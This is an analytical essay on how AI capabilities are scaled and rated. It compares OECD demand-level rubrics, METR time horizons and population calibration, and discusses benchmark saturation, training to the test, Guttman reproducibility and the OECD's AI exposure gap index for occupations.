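Prunty and colleagues wrote their rubrics with the human population in mind, using level 1 for demands that most adults would meet and level 5 for those that only a small minority would. They do not claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population, and they leave the comparison with human results, and profiles of human workers, to later work.

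The researchers tested whether their method could recover known abilities by simulating answers from 20 artificial systems and estimating the systems' abilities from those answers. The correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84 over the eight dimensions. Because the simulation used the same formula as the estimation, this shows only that the calculation works if the formula is right, not that a level 3 task is 2.72 times as difficult as a level 2 task. That factor comes from fixing λ at 1, which the researchers did because one system's results don't contain enough information to estimate it. With λ at 2, the factor would have been 7.4.

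### METR's time horizon

METR anchors its scale in time instead of a rubric. It times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* describes how a system's success rate varies with task length as another logistic curve.

Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, and its time horizon is four hours:

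| Time a skilled person needs | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

An employer who needs success four times out of five should therefore plan around one-hour tasks rather than four-hour ones. The time horizon and the abilities that Zhou and colleagues calculate share this weakness because both use a 50% success rate as their standard.

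Measuring capability in time has the great advantage that ratios need no explanation. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and its Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With this correction, the tasks on which the newer model succeeded half the time take people roughly four to five times as long as those on which the older model did. A rise from level 2 to level 3 on an OECD scale cannot be expressed as such a ratio.

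But a long task is not always difficult. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is correct. It takes longer than one addition and is easier to get wrong, but it requires no more mathematical ability, so they score time separately, as volume. Searching 10,000 pages for a surname takes people a long time but is trivial for software. A time horizon is therefore meaningful only for a set of tasks in which the ones that take people longer are also harder for AI. It describes how long a task a system can complete, and two systems could have the same horizon for different reasons.

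In 2026, the best systems reached the end of METR's scale. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). The horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so testers need tasks on which the system mostly fails, and METR had too few tasks that were long enough.

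If a system completes four out of five tasks that take people more than 16 hours, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anything from 28% to 99%. At 28% its time horizon would be below 16 hours, and at 99% it could be many times longer. More long tasks would narrow that range, but they are expensive. If METR wants three skilled people to attempt a task that takes each of them four weeks, it has to pay for twelve weeks of work to place that one task on the scale.

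### Comparison with expert-ranked anchors

The methods differ most in where their order comes from, what the distances between levels mean, and how far they extend beyond current AI:

| Method | What fixes the order | Do distances mean anything? | Levels above current AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-ranked anchors | Consistent rankings of difficulty for AI | No | Yes, by design |
| Demand-level rubrics | Written descriptions and examples | Intended to, by a rule of thumb that human data contradict | Level 5+ has no upper limit, but few questions reach it |
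| Population calibration | The estimated share of people who would succeed | Yes, if the estimates are right | Only where some people can still succeed |
| Exponential difficulty | Written descriptions and examples | Yes, but by assumption | Described up to level 5; no question reached it |
| Time horizon | The time skilled people need | Yes, as ratios of time | No upper limit; unreliable above 16 hours in 2026 |

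Elliott wanted tasks ordered by how hard they are for AI, whereas population calibration orders them by how few people can do them, and the time horizon by how long people take. The two kinds of order are related, however. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites earlier work on additions and anagrams in which AI systems made more errors on problems that people found harder. Testers can check how far this holds for other kinds of task by seeing whether a system's success rate falls as the human-based level rises.

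Rubrics allow the same check. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, success generally fell as demand levels rose. This is direct evidence that the order holds for the language models they tested, and it is stronger evidence than a panel's agreement, measured by a statistic such as Kendall's W. For knowledge of the social sciences, success fell less steeply, so those levels separate successes from failures less well. The rubrics still depend on expert judgement, because the people who wrote them decided what makes comprehension difficult, and every later annotator, human or machine, follows that decision. High agreement among annotators therefore shows that the rubric is clear, but it doesn't show that the levels are in the right order.

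Claims about the distances between levels need more caution than claims about their order. Zhou and colleagues intend a question at level 6 to demand twice as much as one at level 3, which they explain as a halving of the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). This can't be literally true of curves that fall below 50%, as theirs do, because log-odds turn negative there and halving a positive number never makes it negative. On a logistic curve, each level lowers the log-odds by the same amount, so "one level harder" has a fixed meaning for a given system, but "twice as hard" does not.

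A reliable order may be enough for policy. The transport ministry in the earlier example needs to know whether AI can weigh conflicting reports on a bridge collapse, and it gains little from learning that this is 2.72 times as hard as summarising one report. Distances between levels are useful for measuring the speed of progress or averaging over many tasks. Time is the best of these units for that purpose, because it can be measured with a clock, without a rubric or language model.

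Methods that use human results can't set levels for tasks that no human can do. With a base of 10, a question that only one person in the world could answer would be at about level 10, and one that nobody could answer would have no level, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. METR likewise can't time a person on a task that no person can finish. Rubrics and rankings don't have this limit, because annotators and experts only have to read the task. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for questions that now score 5+, which would spread them over levels 5 to 10+ and leave the lower levels unchanged. Until systems began to succeed at the new levels, the order of those levels would be based only on the authors' judgement.

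A panel could add most to a rubric by checking the order of its levels. Each rubric already has three example questions at each of six levels, for a total of 18 possible anchors. Experts who had not seen the levels could rank these examples by difficulty for AI. If their order matched the rubric's, its upper levels would have support from people who did not write it. If they ranked a level 5 example below a level 3 one, the authors could correct the rubric before a language model applied it to thousands of questions.

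## Do the levels and ratings stay valid as AI advances?

The rating, the evidence behind it and the order of the levels can each go out of date for a different reason. Suppose a team rates AI at level 2 for written comprehension because systems leave out qualifications when they summarise long reports. If a new system includes them, the team only has to raise the rating to 3. If developers have since trained their systems on the test reports, the evidence is out of date, because a high score no longer shows how a system would handle a report it hasn't seen. If systems learn to weigh the conflicting bridge reports but still leave out qualifications when they summarise the flood report, levels 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, and a new rating can't fix that.

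The OECD argues that its framework will stay "stable and informative" until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, because human abilities are relatively fixed. It adds that AI progress can quickly make frameworks outdated if they rely on benchmarks without a human baseline.

This is a good argument for the choice of abilities and for the top of each scale. People will still talk and handle objects in 20 years, and unloading a dishwasher will probably be about as hard for them as it is now. But the argument doesn't apply to the ratings, which the OECD plans to update, or to the benchmark results behind them. It also doesn't show that the order of the levels will last, because the OECD orders them by difficulty for AI, and a new technique can change that order while human abilities stay the same.

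### How quickly evidence can age

Epoch AI, a research institute, built FrontierMath Tier 4 from research-level mathematics problems. The best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

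The two scores come from different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) has 43 problems and is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong, so the original set may have understated AI's ability. But such errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others.

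In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the goal of each small, game-like environment by trial and error, without instructions. People can solve all the environments. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports a best AI score of 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

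That last figure is for the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. A team rating the best available AI could reasonably prefer the 99.9%, since a customer can use the model and that harness together. But if the team used the standard harness one year and the developer's the next, some of the apparent progress would come from the change of harness.

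The OECD published its ratings about seven months after finalising them, and AI performance can change a lot in that time. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, it rose from almost no success to 62.7% in less than six months.

Neither benchmark is an OECD anchoring task, so neither result changes a rating by itself. The benchmarks are also hard to place on the OECD scales. A Tier 4 problem requires far more expert knowledge than level 2 of the Problem-solving scale, but it is already stated in mathematical terms, so it does not test the level 3 ability to turn an everyday description into a structured problem. In 2025, the OECD gave "operating in unknown environments" as an example of a level 4 capability and thought current AI unlikely to affect jobs that need it. The ARC-AGI-3 games are unknown environments of a kind, but they let a system restart after a mistake, which a robot in a burning building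 could not do.

The OECD's 2025 report lists formal reasoning as an area where language models have limited capabilities, in contrast to their broad factual knowledge. After the FrontierMath result, this is hard to defend for mathematical problems whose answers a program can check.

### What does success prove if developers trained for the task?

School tests have had the same problem. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes a US school district that replaced its mathematics test. Third-graders' scores fell sharply, then climbed back to their old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and these pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test. Teachers had apparently prepared each group for the test in use, and much of the improvement didn't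 carry over to another test of the same subject.

Something similar happens with some language models. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

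New problems of the same kind can show that a system has memorised the old ones, but not that its developers have trained it on that kind of problem. If a company trains a model on 100,000 reports from public inquiries, the model may summarise any new flood report well and still leave out the exceptions when it summarises a long insurance contract. To find out whether the model is at level 3, testers would need long texts of several kinds, including some the company had no reason to expect.

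A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the training can weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a system has the general ability that level 3 describes. A system with the ability passes the flood report test 95% of the time. A system without the ability passes 5% of the time if nobody trained it for such reports, and 70% of the time if somebody did. A pass raises the chance that the system has the ability to 89% in the first case but only to 37% in the second. A failure after training lowers it to about 7%. Failing an anchoring task that developers have trained for can therefore still help to rule a level out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the system has reached that level.

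A developer might fairly reply that people train for their work too. A council that only wants summaries of flood reports has no reason to care how the system learnt to write them. But the level descriptor covers long texts in general, and other readers of the rating will rely on that. There is also no sharp line between training for tasks and acquiring an ability. A system trained on enough kinds of text would be good at summarising, and testers could confirm this with kinds it was not trained on.

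Anchored scales are especially vulnerable to this problem because their anchors have to be public. Officials need to see a task to learn what level 3 means, but once the task is published, any developer can optimize a model for it. PISA faces the same conflict, so it publishes some questions as illustrations and keeps others confidential for reuse. The builders of a capability scale could publish one flood report and keep 20 texts of comparable difficulty private. They would need experts to confirm that the texts are comparable and would have to replace any that leaked.

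Repeated questions also help PISA compare one round with the next. A team that replaces a saturated benchmark could do something similar by running the same systems on the old and new versions. If a system scored 60% on the old version and 45% on the new one, the team would know that the change of test caused the 15-point drop.

### When the order of the levels fails

If the levels are in the right order, a system that can do a task should also be able to do the ones below it. In *A Basis for Scaling Qualitative Data* (1944), the sociologist Louis Guttman proposed a way to measure how closely results fit such an order, which he called reproducibility:

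reproducibility = 1 − (number of errors) / (number of results)

The errors are the fewest results that someone would have to change so that no system fails a task below one it passes. Here are made-up results for the comprehension scale:

| System | Level 1, medicine leaflet | Level 2, news report | Level 3, flood report | Level 4, bridge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search software | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
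| Older language model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Specialised summariser | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Newest language model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

There is one error in 16 results, so reproducibility is 0.94, which meets the minimum of 0.90 that researchers who use this measure usually ask for. But the error belongs to the newest system, the one a ministry will want to know about, and reproducibility for that system alone is 0.75. The overall figure can stay high because old systems fit the order, even when new ones don't, so a team should repeat the check with recent systems each time it updates the ratings.

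Such a result is plausible because the two tasks are hard in different ways. The bridge reports require judgement about conflicting evidence, while the flood report requires care over 60 pages. A developer could improve an AI's judgement without making it more careful over long documents.

The OECD expects AI progress to stay uneven, which it describes with Dell'Acqua and colleagues' term "jagged frontier", and it treats this as a reason to track many abilities separately. Separate tracking can capture unevenness between scales, but unevenness can also occur within one. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes a scenario in which AI at Level 3, the midpoint of the Problem-solving scale, helps respond to a pandemic. The AI detects the outbreak, directs experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a treatment, but its social and ethical reasoning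 is more limited. Level 3 also requires reasoning about what people think and intend, so the system is very strong at one part of its level and may be barely adequate at another.

If two levels turn out to be in the wrong order, the builders could swap them, but a 3 would then mean something different from a 3 in earlier editions. Splitting the scale would avoid this, though it would give readers another number to follow. With either change, the builders could publish ratings on both the old and new versions for one edition, so that readers could tell which rating changes came from AI's progress and which from the revision.

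### What has become of the OECD's plan for updates?

In 2025 the OECD set out how it would keep the indicators current. For each update, its staff would look for better results on the benchmarks already linked to the scales, search the literature for new benchmarks, and turn what they found into statements about AI's current level. The OECD's network of AI researchers and psychologists would then check these statements. The plan also included work on tests that don't exist yet and on abilities that AI doesn't have yet:

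| Part of the plan | OECD's date | Public record by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method for updating the ratings | Rest of 2025 | No published method |
| First update | Beginning of 2026 | No new ratings |
| Expert survey | Recruit in 2025, then monthly from 2026 | No published results |
| Repository of AI tests | No date | Open to contributions |
| Study of possible breakthroughs | 2026 | None published |
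| Workshop on missing tests | 2026 | No announcement |
| Development of new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |

In June 2026, the main web page of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed one publication from that year, the measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, dated 26 May. The measure belongs to the second of the project's two priorities for 2026, which the OECD describes as linking AI capabilities to job tasks and skills.

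Two of the missing items, the workshop and the study of breakthroughs, were not late in June because they could take place at any time in 2026. But the first update was due at the beginning of the year, and the OECD had also told general readers to expect it in early 2026. Work may have been under way without any public sign, but a ministry can only use published ratings. The OECD had also promised a first comprehensive version of the indicators, to follow once it had feedback and a systematic way of updating them.

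The monthly survey could do the most to shorten the delay, because experts can answer a question about a new system within days. The OECD also hopes it will show when researchers begin to work on problems that used to be too hard. A standing panel would also avoid some of the trouble the OECD had with expert judgement. If one member is always 15 points too optimistic and another always 15 points too pessimistic, their answers will differ, but these constant errors don't affect how much each person's answers change from month to month. The panel may therefore be better at detecting that AI has improved than at judging how good it is.

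To study breakthroughs, the OECD wants expert groups to read the main research plans in the field and describe what would change on the scales if the research succeeded. These descriptions could warn a ministry before a rating rises. But nobody can tell from a research plan whether the research will work, so some of the warnings would be false alarms.

The new tests are the slowest part. The OECD would identify levels without an adequate benchmark or competition, and in the long term it wants an independent testing programme for them. With development starting in 2027, AI could pass some of these levels before a test exists. Judging by the histories of the two benchmarks, this is a real possibility for tasks that systems can do on a computer. There would probably be more time to develop tests for robots, since a laboratory has to build and run the machines.

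### What depends on the ratings: the AI exposure measure

The exposure measure compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels that each occupation requires, and summarises the difference in an "AI Capability Gap index". The OECD intends it for assessing how AI may affect work and skills over the next five to ten years. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD doesn't present the measure as a forecast of automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what people choose to do.

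The OECD's 2025 plan for such a measure begins with a survey of job experts, who judge the levels required by a sample of occupations and tasks. AI-based techniques and statistical inference then extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives some of the results:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
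|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal; educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero.

The simplest index of this kind adds up the levels that AI lacks. The following formula is an illustration and may differ from the OECD's own:

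G = Σ max(0, r − a)

For each scale, r is the level the job requires and a is the level AI has reached. The formula counts any surplus of a over r as zero, so strong language skills can't make up for poor dexterity.

Teaching is a useful example because the OECD has published tentative requirements for one of its central tasks, adapting methods and materials to students' needs. With the ratings of November 2024, the gap would be:

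| Scale | Level required | AI's rating | Gap | Gap if AI's language rating rose to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 | 6 |

The total of 7 for three scales already exceeds the 5.8 that InvestmentNews reports for educational instruction. The OECD may have used a different formula or lower requirements, and the group also includes jobs less demanding than this task.

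Raising AI's language rating by one level makes little difference for the teacher, since AI would still fall short on all three scales. The rating matters more for a bookkeeping clerk if the job requires level 3 in language and AI already meets its requirements on the other scales. The gap is then 0 with the OECD's borderline language rating of 3, but would be 1 with a rating of 2.

Such changes can affect many occupations at once. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, exposure would spread from clerical work to computing and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. An error in an AI rating can also affect many occupations. If job experts overstate what accountants need and understate what surveyors need, the two mistakes may cancel out in an average over occupations. But rating AI's language ability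 one level too low can only overstate the gap between what a job needs and what AI can do, and it does so in every occupation that needs more language ability than that rating.

The age of the ratings therefore matters. When the exposure measure appeared in May 2026, the OECD's newest published ratings were from November 2024. If the measure uses those ratings, its "current" AI was already 18 months old. Progress since then can only narrow the gaps, so the measure's reassuring results would be the first to become doubtful, while the gaps of zero for clerks would not change.

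A total gap of zero is also the easiest result to interpret, because it means AI has reached the required level on every scale, however the levels are numbered. Adding gaps into a larger total treats a level on one scale as equal to a level on another. A job two levels beyond AI in social interaction and a job one level beyond it in both language and vision would each have a total of 2, but the scales don't indicate which gap developers will close first. The separate gaps are more useful, and the OECD stresses that some occupations are exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

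The requirements can go out of date as well. If a firm gives its routine invoices to AI, its bookkeepers may spend their time on disputes with customers, which takes more social skill. The occupation would keep its name, but the gap between its requirements and AI's abilities would have grown without any change in AI.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) urges policy makers to move from prediction to preparedness. The gap index could help with this if the OECD published each occupation's gap at today's ratings and again with each rating one level higher. A labour ministry could then see which occupations' gaps would reach zero next and start planning retraining before the next update.
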